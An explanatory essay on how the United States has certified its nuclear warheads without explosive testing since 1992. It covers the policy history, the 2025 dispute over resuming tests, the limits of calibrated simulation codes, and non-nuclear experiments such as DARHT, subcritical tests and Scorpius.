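# Nuclear stockpile stewardship without explosive testing as evidence on whether simulation can replace tests

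## How the United States stopped testing warheads and what it put in place

Nuclear stockpile stewardship is the programme through which the United States maintains its nuclear warheads and certifies that they work, without exploding any. It began in 1993, a year after the last American nuclear test. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy, now runs it through three laboratories: Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design the nuclear parts of warheads, and Sandia, which engineers most of the rest. Their scientists rely on computer simulation, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, inspection of stored weapons, and data from more than a thousand earlier tests. Every year the laboratory directors report on whether the warheads still work and whether a nuclear test is needed to find out.

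### Warheads and the purposes of testing

A modern American warhead has two stages. The first, called the primary, has a core component containing plutonium, known as the pit. Conventional explosives compress the pit and start a nuclear chain reaction. The energy from that explosion sets off the secondary, which produces most of the warhead's yield (the nuclear energy it releases). Thousands of other parts arm the weapon, fire it and keep it safe, and engineers can test those on a bench or in a test flight. The two nuclear stages matter most, but they can be run in full only by setting off a nuclear explosion, so a country that stops explosive testing loses its only direct test of them.

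The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear explosive tests between 1945 and 1992, by its own count. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), 928 of them took place at the Nevada site, 100 of those in the atmosphere. Most tests were for developing designs. A laboratory fired a device, studied the measurements, changed something and fired again. Some tests checked that a warhead would produce no nuclear yield if its explosives went off in an accident. Others exposed military equipment to the effects of a nuclear explosion to see what survived. More rarely, the laboratories took a weapon out of storage and exploded it to see whether it still worked.

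Even in the busiest years of testing, nobody fired enough stored warheads of one type to calculate a failure rate from the results. Confidence in a stored weapon came from a modest number of tests during its development, from taking samples apart and inspecting them, and from the judgement of the people who had designed it. The end of testing removed a way to correct that judgement.

### From moratorium to programme

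The United States conducted its last nuclear test, code-named Divider, in Nevada on 23 September 1992. Nine days later President George H. W. Bush signed a spending law that contained the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment. The amendment halted testing for nine months, then allowed up to fifteen more tests, most of them for safety, and banned tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". President Bill Clinton extended the pause in July 1993, and the laboratories conducted none of the fifteen permitted tests.

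The amendment lifts its prohibition if a foreign state tests after the deadline, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so. The United States has still not tested because successive presidents have kept a policy against it, which a president can change.

Clinton signed two directives in 1993 that set the policy. The government has never published the first, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the directive continued the moratorium and required the Department of Energy to preserve its ability to test again. The second made stewardship the policy for maintaining the stockpile, whether under the moratorium or a future treaty. From the start, then, the government planned to do without tests while paying to keep the option of resuming them.

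Victor Reis, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, became the Energy Department's assistant secretary for defense programs in August 1993 and had to devise the programme. He describes how he did so in an interview, *The architect of stockpile stewardship* (Spivey, 2020). The three laboratories had traditionally opposed a complete test ban and competed to design the next weapon. Reis asked each director to send one senior weapons designer and one senior scientist to a private meeting, and told them that the country would probably build no more new weapons and hold no more tests. Their task from then on was to judge the condition of ageing warheads by experiment and simulation. The computers this required did not exist, so the laboratories worked with IBM and other manufacturers to create them.

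The Department of Defense was incredulous. Reis recalls the objection as "We always test our airplanes before we fly them!" The objection is fair, but the comparison is limited because the warheads' designs had already gone through nuclear tests. The Pentagon had to accept that old warheads of these designs could stay in service without another nuclear test, but nobody was asking it to accept a new design.

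Reis, one of the founders of stewardship, says in a Los Alamos magazine that it has turned out better than they expected. His role and the venue are reasons to give that verdict somewhat less weight. The account of the bargain is more useful because it is frank about motives. The laboratories were sceptical but agreed to give the programme their best effort if the funding came.

### The JASON study and the treaty

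By 1995 the government had to decide what kind of ban it wanted. Some officials favoured a treaty that allowed very small nuclear explosions. The Energy Department asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government on technical defence matters, to study the question. The physicist Sidney Drell led the study, which included experienced weapons designers. Their report, *Nuclear Testing* (1995), found that the United States could have high confidence in the warheads it intended to keep, based on the record of past tests and the understanding gained from decades of analysing it. The group saw little value in the smallest explosions because they would not test the most important part of a primary's operation. Tests of about half a kiloton (the energy of 500 tons of TNT) could tell designers more, but mainly if they continued for many years, and allowing them indefinitely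 would largely defeat the purpose of a test ban.

JASON's conclusions concerned warheads that had already been through nuclear testing, and they do not by themselves justify confidence in anything else. They were enough to support the decision to seek a test ban. On 11 August 1995, days after JASON released them, Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size.

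The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and Clinton signed it that day. It bans nuclear explosions but does not define them. The United States applies what it calls the zero-yield standard, under which a state must refrain from "any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind". In a supercritical reaction, each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger round. The standard permits subcritical experiments, which use chemical explosives on plutonium or uranium without starting such a reaction. Britain and France hold to the same standard. Russia and China may read the treaty as allowing experiments with a very small nuclear yield, according to a National Academies report that the Congressional Research Service cites, and much of the present dispute is about that difference.

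The treaty has never entered into force because it needs ratification by all 44 listed states. Of these, India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting present. Ratification required two thirds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that opponents, most of them Republicans, argued that the treaty would hamper future modernisation of the arsenal and that adversaries would cheat without detection. They also distrusted stewardship. The programme was six years old, its most powerful computers and largest experimental machines were unfinished, and a permanent ban would make the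 deterrent depend on their success. Reis remembers the same doubts from the early years, when the concern was that the laboratories would have too little data and that confidence would decline over time. The laboratory directors told the Senate that the programme had good prospects but that its success was not guaranteed.

The administration answered that the laboratories had so far vouched for the stockpile every year. It argued that a freeze would favour the United States, which had tested more than any other country and had better computers. It also said that if the government lost confidence in a type of warhead that the deterrent depended on, the President would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test.

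The two sides made opposite predictions about how existing warheads would age, and those predictions could be checked over time. They disagreed much less about new warheads than the vote suggests. The treaty's preamble describes an end to testing as a way to constrain the development of nuclear weapons and to end work on advanced new types. Supporters saw that as a benefit and opponents as a drawback, but both assumed that a state that could not test would have trouble developing a really new weapon.

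### The annual assessment

To answer the Pentagon's objection, Reis had suggested to General John Shalikashvili, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that he ask the laboratory directors face to face whether they could maintain the stockpile without testing. Shalikashvili did, and said someone should ask again every year. Clinton adopted the idea in 1995, and Congress wrote the procedure into law in the defence authorisation act for 2003.

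The law requires reports from the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia and from the commander of United States Strategic Command, the military headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. They assess the safety, reliability, performance and military effectiveness of each type of warhead in the stockpile. Their reports go to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, then to the President, who must send them on to Congress as written, with any comments kept separate. Each laboratory must also appoint a team of experts to challenge its findings before the director signs the report.

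Each official must state whether any problem calls for an underground nuclear test. If so, the report must identify the test and explain why nothing short of it would do. The Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters provides for telling the two secretaries, the President and Congress about an urgent defect at once, without waiting for the annual cycle. Frank Rose, a former deputy head of NNSA, told Axios in *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs* (2025) that the government has been able to give the yearly assurance without a test since the late 1990s.

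The directors who give that assurance run laboratories that depend on the stewardship budget, so a sceptic can reasonably doubt that they would be eager to announce the programme had failed. But this incentive is weaker than it looks, because their laboratories opposed a test ban for decades, and a director who asked for a test would be asking for something that many weapons designers once considered indispensable. Reis stresses reputation, saying that the laboratories must give their technical answer even when it goes against policy, and that policymakers must believe them when they do. No director has called for a test, so it is not yet known whether that would work.

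### The order of October 2025

The present dispute began on 29 October 2025, when President Donald Trump wrote on social media that "because of other countries testing programs" the Department of War was to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". It did not arise from a problem in a warhead. *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (Deep Cuts, 2026) notes that the post came shortly after Russia announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Those were trials of delivery systems and involved no nuclear explosion. Trump's order was directed to the Department of War, but *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, from Stanford's security studies centre, CISAC, points out that NNSA, not that department, would conduct any nuclear test.

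Four days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests under discussion were "system tests" and "what we call non-critical explosions", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that the laboratories had completed their latest certification only a few weeks before the post. A sudden technical need for testing would therefore have surprised their directors.

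The complaint about other countries has some substance at very low yields. Since 2019 the State Department has said that Russia conducted nuclear weapons experiments with yields above zero. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had used decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. NPR (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry called the claims "outright lies". Fortune (2025) reported that Russia also denies testing and says it will test if the United States does.

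Eleven days after the speech, no other government had confirmed the charge against China, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). Robert Floyd, who heads the test ban treaty's monitoring organisation, said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the stated time, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Alleges 2020 Chinese Nuclear Test, Monitor Says System Detected No Blast*. The lack of a detection does not rule out a small, muffled test, because the network was designed to detect larger explosions.

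The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since the order. The Council on Foreign Relations said so on 24 September 2026, eleven months after the order, and no test was reported in the following two months. An underground blast in Nevada on 30 September used only chemical explosives, and NNSA (2026) announced that it was meant to improve detection of other countries' low-yield tests. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention testing.

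Both those who want to resume testing and those who fear it now focus on new weapons. One former Trump administration official argued in 2024 that the United States should "test new nuclear weapons" to keep its technical lead over Russia and China. Some analysts worry that NNSA's work on new warhead designs will create demand for tests. This debate goes beyond what Reis promised the Pentagon, because the laboratories set up stewardship to keep tested designs working. That leaves open whether its success is evidence about designs that nobody has tested, including those an AI system might produce.

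## What the computer codes calculate and how they were calibrated

American weapon designers have used computers since ENIAC, one of the first electronic machines, on which they estimated the yield of early thermonuclear designs. While testing continued, their programs could be fairly crude, because designers used them to develop an idea or follow a trend and then fired a device to check the result. The Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023), an official history of the weapons computing programme, describes how simulation became a key element in certification after 1992. Certification is the laboratories' formal statement that a warhead meets its requirements. Whether simulation is reliable enough for this purpose depends on how the programs, or codes, calculate an answer, and on how much of the answer comes from physics rather than from fitting old test results.

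### From cells to a simulated explosion

A simulation divides the device into a mesh of small cells. The computer stores a few numbers for each cell, such as density, temperature and velocity. It uses the laws of physics to calculate how those numbers change over a very short interval, called the time step, then stores the new values and repeats the calculation.

*Delivering Insight* (Larzelere 2009), a history of the programme's first decade by one of its early leaders, explains time steps with a cannonball dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A ball released at height *H* is at height *H* − ½*gt*² after *t* seconds, where *g* is about 9.8 metres per second squared. From 50 metres up, the ball is at 45.1 metres after one second and 30.4 metres after two. This formula gives the ball's height at any moment, but nobody has such a formula for a warhead, because what happens in each cell depends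 on its neighbours. The computer therefore has to calculate all the earlier moments before it can calculate a later one.

In a Lagrangian mesh, the cells move and deform with the material, which suits solids. In an Eulerian mesh, the cells stay fixed and the material flows through them, which suits fluids. Los Alamos and Livermore combine the two methods because the materials in a weapon start as solids at room temperature and can reach tens of millions of degrees.

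The codes also have to model several kinds of physics at once, including the motion of materials, the flow of heat and radiation, and nuclear reactions, so they are called multiphysics codes. These processes affect one another within each step. For example, when radiation heats a material, the material expands, which changes how easily more radiation can pass through it.

The laws of motion are the same for every material, but material properties differ, so the code looks them up in tables. One table, the equation of state, relates a material's pressure to its density and temperature. Others give its opacity (how strongly it blocks radiation) or the likelihood of particular nuclear reactions. Scientists prepare these tables with separate models and experiments. An error in a table affects every cell that contains the material, and making the cells smaller does not remove it. The code also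 has to estimate the effects of turbulent swirls smaller than a cell, which it cannot represent.

### Errors along the chain

In *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016) explain that the primary sets off the secondary with X-rays, which a case traps inside the weapon. According to a Department of Energy brochure (2015), when testing ended, scientists split a weapon's operation into steps, studied each with models and experiments, and put the steps back together in the large codes.

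Combining the steps is difficult because each one supplies the starting conditions for the next. As an invented example, suppose a code overestimates the output of one step by 2 per cent, and the output of the next step rises by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent of extra input. The second result is then about 6 per cent too high, before the second step adds any error of its own. A third step with the same sensitivity would bring the error to nearly 20 per cent. A step that responds weakly to its input would shrink the error instead. Experiments on separate steps cannot fully show how these errors combine, and only nuclear explosive tests measured the whole chain.

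### Knobs

Those tests gave designers limited measurements. Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, explains that a nuclear weapon is "optically thick", meaning that information from inside the device does not easily reach the instruments. Designers could infer the yield and some other gross features, but they rarely learned from the test why the device had behaved as it did, and had to work that out from simulations and non-nuclear experiments. Miller was responsible for more than a dozen nuclear tests at Livermore and later directed the laboratory.

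When a code disagreed with a test, designers adjusted what people in the field call a knob, a number in the program that the known physics does not fix. A knob might stand for a process too complicated for the computers of the time, or for a property that nobody had measured. Calibration means changing these numbers until the output matches past measurements. Miller recalls that designers had to calibrate their simulations extensively to individual tests, and that different tests within one family of designs often needed different settings. This is a bad sign, because a knob that stands for a property of nature should have the same value in similar devices.

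Calibration was still a sensible practice while another test could expose a mistake, but a calibrated code can match a test only because its errors cancel. Suppose a device gains 100 units of energy from one process and loses 40 through another. A test measures the net result, 60. The code wrongly calculates a gain of 110, but the designer, who can see only the total, adjusts the losses to 50, so the code also gives 60. If someone then redesigns the device to halve the losses, the real device produces 100 − 20 = 80 units, while the code predicts 110 − 25 = 85 because its errors no longer cancel. A separate measurement of the gain would have revealed the problem before the redesign.

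According to the Department of Energy's official history, scientists used "fudge" factors in their models of materials. These were good enough for following a trend from a known experiment but "wholly inadequate" for predicting conditions that nobody had observed. The founders of the computing programme worried that heavily tuned codes would limit designers to the devices of the testing era when ageing warheads might start to develop new problems, so they favoured models based on the underlying physical processes.

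### The missing energy

The best-known public case of replacing an adjustable parameter with physics is the "energy balance" problem. In the 1960s Livermore developed its first codes that could follow radiation and moving material in two dimensions. When designers applied them to past nuclear tests, the tests appeared to violate the conservation of energy. Miller calls this a mystery of "missing energy". The laboratories have not published which process was responsible or how large the discrepancy was.

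Designers could tolerate the problem as long as they could check a new warhead with a test. After 1992 they had no new test results to check their codes against, so finding the cause became important.

In 2009 the Energy Department gave its Lawrence Award to Omar Hurricane, a Livermore physicist who worked on secondaries. The citation, DOE Office of Science's *Omar Hurricane, 2009*, credits him with advancing understanding of a "longstanding nuclear weapons physics anomaly". The anomaly, which the citation does not name, is very probably the energy balance problem. Miller, who nominated Hurricane, said at the time that he had worked on the anomaly nearly thirty years earlier, and that attempts to find a physics-based model had failed for years.

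The work took about a decade, according to Physics Today's *LLNL Physicist Omar Hurricane wins prestigious E.O. Lawrence Award* (2009). Hurricane's team first had to identify the processes involved, which came from two very different areas of physics. They then built computational tools to predict those processes and tested the predictions with experiments. Hurricane compared these steps to realising that gravity keeps the planets in orbit, writing the mathematics that predicts the orbits, and comparing the mathematics with observations of the sky. The head of Livermore's weapons work said the result was a predictive model that applied across a wide range of conditions in the stockpile.

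A model of this kind is better than an adjustable factor because scientists can test it separately from the yield of a whole device. If it matches those experiments and also reproduces old nuclear tests without further adjustment, the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. How closely it reproduces the tests is classified, so outsiders have to rely on the word of people at the laboratory that did the work.

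The case also weakens the argument for trusting codes on their record. The codes had a serious flaw for some forty years, and the United States used them to help build warheads until production stopped in 1992, so the success of those warheads did not show that the codes were right. Designers knew about the flaw only because nuclear tests had contradicted the calculations. Those tests would not have revealed an equally large error that affected only devices unlike any yet tested.

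Miller reports that the laboratories have since explained many other anomalies. They now compare a simulation with all the tests in a broad category of warheads at once, often without significantly changing its calibration. But he adds that no single approach to simulation can yet reproduce the entire test record, so although the laboratories have removed many of the calibration knobs, some remain.

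### The computing programme

Better physics in the codes required faster computers. Reis and colleagues recount that in 1993 the programme's planners estimated they had ten years to build machines 10,000 times faster than the best then available. One reason for the deadline was that designers with testing experience would soon retire. Congress first funded the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, now called Advanced Simulation and Computing, in the budget year that began in October 1995, giving it $85 million, nearly twice what President Clinton had requested. By 2001 its annual budget had reached $747 million.

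The new machines relied on massively parallel processing, in which thousands of processors work on different parts of a problem at the same time. The technology was young, and many of the companies that made such computers were going out of business.

| Machine and laboratory | Year | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red, Sandia | 1996 | 1 trillion |
| ASC Purple, Livermore | 2005 | 100 trillion |
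| Blue Gene/L, Livermore | 2007 | 500 trillion |
| Roadrunner, Los Alamos | 2008 | 1,000 trillion |
| Sequoia, Livermore | 2012 | 17,000 trillion |
| El Capitan, Livermore | 2024 | 1,742,000 trillion |

Some of these figures are theoretical peaks and others are measured speeds, so small differences between them mean little. The Department of Energy's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan* gives El Capitan's measured speed as 1.742 exaflops, or 1.742 billion billion calculations per second. That made it the fastest known computer in the world until June 2026, when China's LineShine overtook it. LineShine kept first place in November, according to *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026). *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflops, against 1.809 for El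 Capitan after improvements.

Smaller cells quickly use up even gains of this size. Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional simulation produces eight times as many cells. The time step usually has to halve as well, because the calculation can become unstable if a disturbance crosses more than one cell in a single step. The simulation then takes sixteen times as much computing. Making the cells ten times narrower takes about 10,000 times as much, which is the entire increase that the planners wanted in 1993. El Capitan is about 1.7 million times faster than ASCI Red, but if the laboratories used all of that extra speed for smaller cells, the cells would be only about 36 times narrower.

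In practice the laboratories divide the added computing power among several uses. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025) lists better physics, finer three-dimensional simulations and large sets of runs as the main reasons for needing the machine. A two-dimensional simulation has to assume that the device is symmetrical, but real warheads have joints and imperfections and may age unevenly. At the start of the programme a full three-dimensional simulation was extremely difficult, if it was possible at all. Such simulations now regularly replace two-dimensional ones in the laboratories' assessments. In 2018 scientists used Sierra, El Capitan's predecessor, to simulate two fluids mixing in a sphere with 98 billion cells.

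Designers use large sets of runs, called ensembles, to explore uncertainty. If they know a material property only to within a few per cent, they can repeat the simulation many times with different values in that range and see how far the results spread. They need that spread to compare a warhead's margin with the uncertainty about it. Rob Neely, who directs Livermore's part of the programme, told Nextgov (*Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer is officially fastest in the world*, 2024) that El Capitan could finish a set of runs in hours or days that would have taken earlier machines weeks or months.

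But the spread includes only the uncertainties that somebody thought to vary. If the code lacks an important process, a thousand runs can all give nearly the same wrong answer. More computing power can expose errors caused by coarse cells or by simplifications that designers made to save time, but it can't supply missing measurements. The codes of the 1990s suggested that the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's laser, could ignite a capsule of fusion fuel, but by 2016 it had not done so. For the same reason, a faster computer does not give China the data from America's 1,054 tests.

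### Verification and validation

In 1997 the programme's managers decided that they were spending too little on checking the codes, and added a separate effort for verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a code solves its equations correctly. Programmers can do this without an experiment, by giving the code a problem whose exact answer they know or by repeatedly shrinking the cells to see whether the result settles. But as Larzelere points out, a code can correctly solve the wrong problem. Validation therefore means checking whether the equations describe the real world, by comparing the code's results with measurements that were not used to calibrate it.

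Agreement with the data used for calibration is not validation. A tuned code matches those data because someone tuned it to match.

Validation is most convincing when the prediction comes before the measurement. Sandia's engineers made such a prediction while refurbishing the B61 bomb, which the new F-35 fighter was to carry. They needed to know the conditions inside the aircraft's bomb bay before an aircraft was available, so they simulated them, and later flight tests confirmed that the simulations were accurate. In Sandia's other prominent success, the physical tests came first. During work on the W76-1, a submarine missile warhead, a part in a safety component kept failing in those tests, and nobody could explain why until a detailed simulation revealed the conditions under which the part could fail.

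Neither example involved the nuclear stages. The most recent full test of those stages was in 1992, and code developers can know every result in advance. They can calibrate a code on some tests and check it against others, but they are likely to keep the models that do well on the whole record, so the tests they set aside are not a wholly independent check.

Mark Schneider, who wants the United States to resume testing, argued in September 2025 that nobody has shown that they can predict the nuclear performance of weapons in their current, aged state, and that nobody could without a test programme. Miller replies that the laboratories regularly make such predictions. They measure some effects of ageing directly, study others in scaled experiments, compare aged materials with fresh ones, and weigh the remaining uncertainty against the warhead's margin.

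Miller makes the stronger case about ageing weapons, because the design has worked in a test, the changes since then are mostly small, and scientists can examine many of them in a laboratory. His reply is less helpful for a new design, because reproducing a thousand known results, though impressive, is easier than predicting an unknown one.

### Inside and outside the measured range

Simulating an old design relies more on interpolation, which means predicting within the range of conditions already measured, while simulating a new one relies more on extrapolation, which means predicting outside that range.

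Suppose the true law is *y* = *x*², but a scientist does not know that and has measurements only for *x* between 0 and 1. The scientist fits the straight line with the smallest average squared error over that range, which is *y* = *x* − 1/6. The fit is quite good. The error is largest at the two ends, where it is 1/6, or about 0.17, and it is about 0.08 at *x* = 0.5.

| *x* | True value | Straight line | Error |
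|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.83 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 2.83 | 6.17 |

At *x* = 3 the line is wrong by about 6.2, which is 37 times its worst error inside the measured range. Calculating the slope to a hundred decimal places would not improve that prediction, and neither would collecting more measurements between 0 and 1 and fitting another straight line to them. The extra measurements might show that the points follow a curve, but only if the scientist was willing to give up the line.

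A scientist who understood the process well enough to know that *y* depends on the square of *x* could predict the value at 3 much better from measurements below 1. Code developers hope to make this kind of prediction by replacing adjustable knobs with physics. But the prediction assumes that the same law holds up to 3. If a new process begins at *x* = 2, measurements below 1 would not reveal it, and the prediction would be wrong even if the scientist understood the original process correctly.

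Interpolation is harder to tell from extrapolation for a warhead because it has many properties, not just one *x*. Past tests may have included some devices with a high value of one property and others with a high value of another, but none with both. A new design with both would be within the tested range for each property but unlike any device tested.

People who trust the codes describe their limits in similar terms. Zimmerman and Dorn, in *Computer Simulation and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, expected the programme to let the United States keep its existing stockpile indefinitely. They thought the country could even introduce new weapons using simulation and non-nuclear tests, provided the design concepts were similar to ones proven in nuclear tests. Miller sets a similar condition, that changes must be well grounded in the test record and leave sufficient margin. Neither condition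 includes a formula for deciding whether a design is similar enough, so experienced designers have to judge, relying partly on the codes to work out which differences matter.

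## What experiments without a nuclear explosion can measure

Since 1992, new data on how the nuclear stages of a warhead behave have come from experiments that reproduce only part of a nuclear explosion. Some use a full-size mock-up with a substitute for plutonium. Others use real plutonium, but too little to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Engineers also fly otherwise complete weapons with inert nuclear parts. Each experiment leaves something out to prevent a nuclear explosion, so it cannot reveal errors in how the simulation code treats the missing part.

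### Whether the parts move as predicted

In a hydrodynamic test, scientists set off the conventional explosives in a mock-up of a primary, with a substitute in place of the plutonium. The substitute cannot sustain a chain reaction, so the test has no nuclear yield. The test is called hydrodynamic because solids start to behave like liquids under enough pressure and shock, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress.

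Los Alamos takes X-ray pictures of these implosions at the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility, or DARHT. It has two electron accelerators at right angles, and each fires electrons into a metal target, which gives off a pulse of X-rays so short that the imploding metal barely moves during it. Detectors on the far side record the X-rays that get through.

The X-ray image of the implosion is a shadow. If one layer of metal lets through a tenth of the X-rays, three such layers let through a thousandth, so scientists can work out from the brightness of each point how much material the rays crossed. But they can't tell where along the path the material was. A second view from the side rules out many possibilities, but two shadows still don't determine a three-dimensional shape. Scientists therefore also simulate the implosion, calculate the X-ray image it would produce, and compare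 that image with the real one.

If the images match the simulation, the code probably models the explosives and the motion of the metal correctly. Reis and colleagues write that DARHT's images are full-scale, and that modern instruments analyse implosions far more precisely than instruments could in the testing era. A hydrodynamic test can therefore reveal an uneven implosion that a measurement of total yield might have hidden. But the substitute does not compress exactly as plutonium does, and it does not undergo a chain reaction. Scientists have to replace it with plutonium in the simulation to predict what the real device would do, and DARHT cannot check that step.

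### How plutonium behaves under explosives

Subcritical experiments supply some of the missing information. A chain reaction sustains itself only if each atom that splits causes, on average, at least one more to split. If that average, *k*, is 0.5, each round of splitting is half the size of the one before, and after ten rounds about a thousandth of the original activity is left. If *k* is 0.9, about a third is left. The reaction dies out whenever *k* is below 1, but more slowly the closer *k* is to 1.

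Scientists keep *k* below 1 by limiting the amount of plutonium. For each experiment, they must also complete a safety evaluation showing that the device will stay subcritical even if something goes wrong during preparations, according to the *NNSS Report for February 2026* (2026) from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent federal body.

The experiments take place about 300 metres under the Nevada desert, in a laboratory called PULSE. In the 1990s, crews sealed off each small chamber after a single experiment. Now, according to *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025), scientists put the plutonium and explosives in a steel vessel, which contains the blast and any radioactive material. Two X-ray machines, together called Cygnus, record how the plutonium moves, how its density changes and whether it implodes evenly. Workers then seal the used vessel into the end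 of a tunnel and reuse the room.

Chris Frankle, a Los Alamos physicist who coordinates the instruments, told Gibson that these experiments are "our only source of ground truth on explosively driven plutonium". The experiments test the code's model of plutonium under the same kind of push it receives in a weapon, and scientists can use them to look for the effects of age or a new manufacturing process. They do not show what happens once a growing chain reaction heats the metal.

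These experiments have also been weak on the last part of the implosion. The Federation of American Scientists reported that JASON, the group that advised on the test ban in 1995, later judged subcritical experiments still useful but said "a gap exists" in the country's ability to carry them out and measure the results. JASON identified this gap even though the same review found the margins of all stockpile weapons adequate at the time.

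### How many experiments there have been

In August 2025, the Congressional Research Service counted 34 subcritical experiments since the 1992 moratorium. Its December 2025 update repeats the figure and attributes it to an Energy Department statement from May 2024, so the count was already more than a year old.

The last confirmed total is 34, but it is unclear whether there has been another experiment since. Officials at the Nevada site had expected the next one in April 2025, but NNSA's acting head would not comment on whether it took place, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). On 3 February 2026 Los Alamos approved a containment vessel for a coming experiment, and at the end of March safety board staff watched high-hazard nuclear operations at PULSE and another Nevada facility. DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Activity Report* (2026)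 covers both events but does not record an experiment. The board later stopped posting such reports while it worked with the Energy Department on a review of sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

The pace has been slow. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on the 27th experiment, Pollux, in December 2012. Seven more had taken place by May 2024, or about one every twenty months. NNSA officials said in 2023 that they wanted to reach three a year by the end of the decade, about five times that rate. The underground site needs new equipment to support the higher rate, including a second hoist that DNFSB (2026) links to the planned increase.

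The most recent subcritical experiment the government has confirmed took place on 14 May 2024. NNSA (2024) announced it as the first in the Nimble series, carried out with Livermore to gather data on warhead materials. NNSS, which runs the Nevada site, describes the series as a multi-year effort to support stewardship and warhead modernisation. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment* quotes NNSA as saying that "the experiment performed as predicted".

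That could mean that the plutonium moved as the code had calculated, which would validate the code, or only that the device stayed subcritical and the instruments worked. NNSA published neither the prediction nor the measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding a test of the code this was.

### Scorpius and Zeus

NNSA is building two machines at PULSE to measure what Cygnus cannot. The larger, Scorpius, is an electron accelerator about 120 metres long that will make X-ray images of the end of a plutonium implosion, when the metal is densest and hardest to see through. Cygnus produces X-rays of only medium energy. Scorpius will take four images in quick succession, so scientists can follow the motion instead of inferring it from a single moment. KEYT reports that they will compare the images with ones that the codes generate for the same events.

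The second machine, Zeus, will send a burst of neutrons through the plutonium as explosives compress it. The neutrons split some of the atoms, which give off gamma rays. A detector uses the gamma rays to measure how close the plutonium comes to a self-sustaining reaction. With an X-ray image, scientists can only estimate this indirectly, by calculating *k* from the density and shape they see. Zeus would check that calculation directly, though only for values of *k* below 1.

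Los Alamos National Laboratory once expected Scorpius to be fully operational by 2030. By October 2025 its scientists expected that in the early 2030s, and GAO gives a completion date of fiscal year 2033 and a cost of $2.228 billion. Zeus and the underground construction for both machines are due in 2030 and bring the total to about $3.3 billion. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has announced that the first 24 of the 984 power units Scorpius needs are complete. Engineers are assembling a shorter version of the accelerator to test above ground first, because every piece of the real one has to fit into a mine lift. Until Scorpius works, scientists will have less data to check the codes against for the end of the implosion than for the beginning.

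### Measuring materials one at a time

The codes also need tables of material properties, and the laboratories can measure many of these properties without building anything that resembles a weapon. At JASPER, a gas gun in Nevada, scientists fire a projectile at a small plutonium target at several kilometres per second and measure the speed of the shock wave that crosses it. From the speeds of the projectile and the shock wave, they can calculate the plutonium's pressure and density without using a weapon code.

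Copper shows how the calculation works. Suppose a copper plate travelling at 4 kilometres per second hits an identical plate at rest. By symmetry, the shocked metal moves at half that speed, 2 kilometres per second. Instruments show the shock wave travelling at about 6.9 kilometres per second. At that rate, the shock would cross 6.9 kilometres of copper in one second, while the metal behind it moved forward by 2 kilometres. The shocked copper would then fill only 4.9 kilometres, so its density has risen by a factor of 6.9/4.9, or about 1.4. The pressure is the original density multiplied by the two speeds:

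8,930 kg/m³ × 6,900 m/s × 2,000 m/s ≈ 1.2 × 10¹¹ pascals

That is about 1.2 million times atmospheric pressure. The result depends only on the conservation of mass and momentum, so it can show that an equation of state is wrong even if the code built on it has matched many old tests.

Each shot gives one point in the table. Shots with faster projectiles add more points, but they all lie on one curve, because a single sudden shock that compresses a material by a given amount always heats it by the same amount. The code also needs values away from that curve.

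The Z machine at Sandia can supply some of these measurements. It sends a very strong pulse of stored electricity through a small target, and the current's magnetic field squeezes the sample. Scientists can shape the pulse so that the pressure rises smoothly, which leaves the material cooler than a shock would at the same pressure. They can also use Z to produce intense X-rays for measuring opacity.

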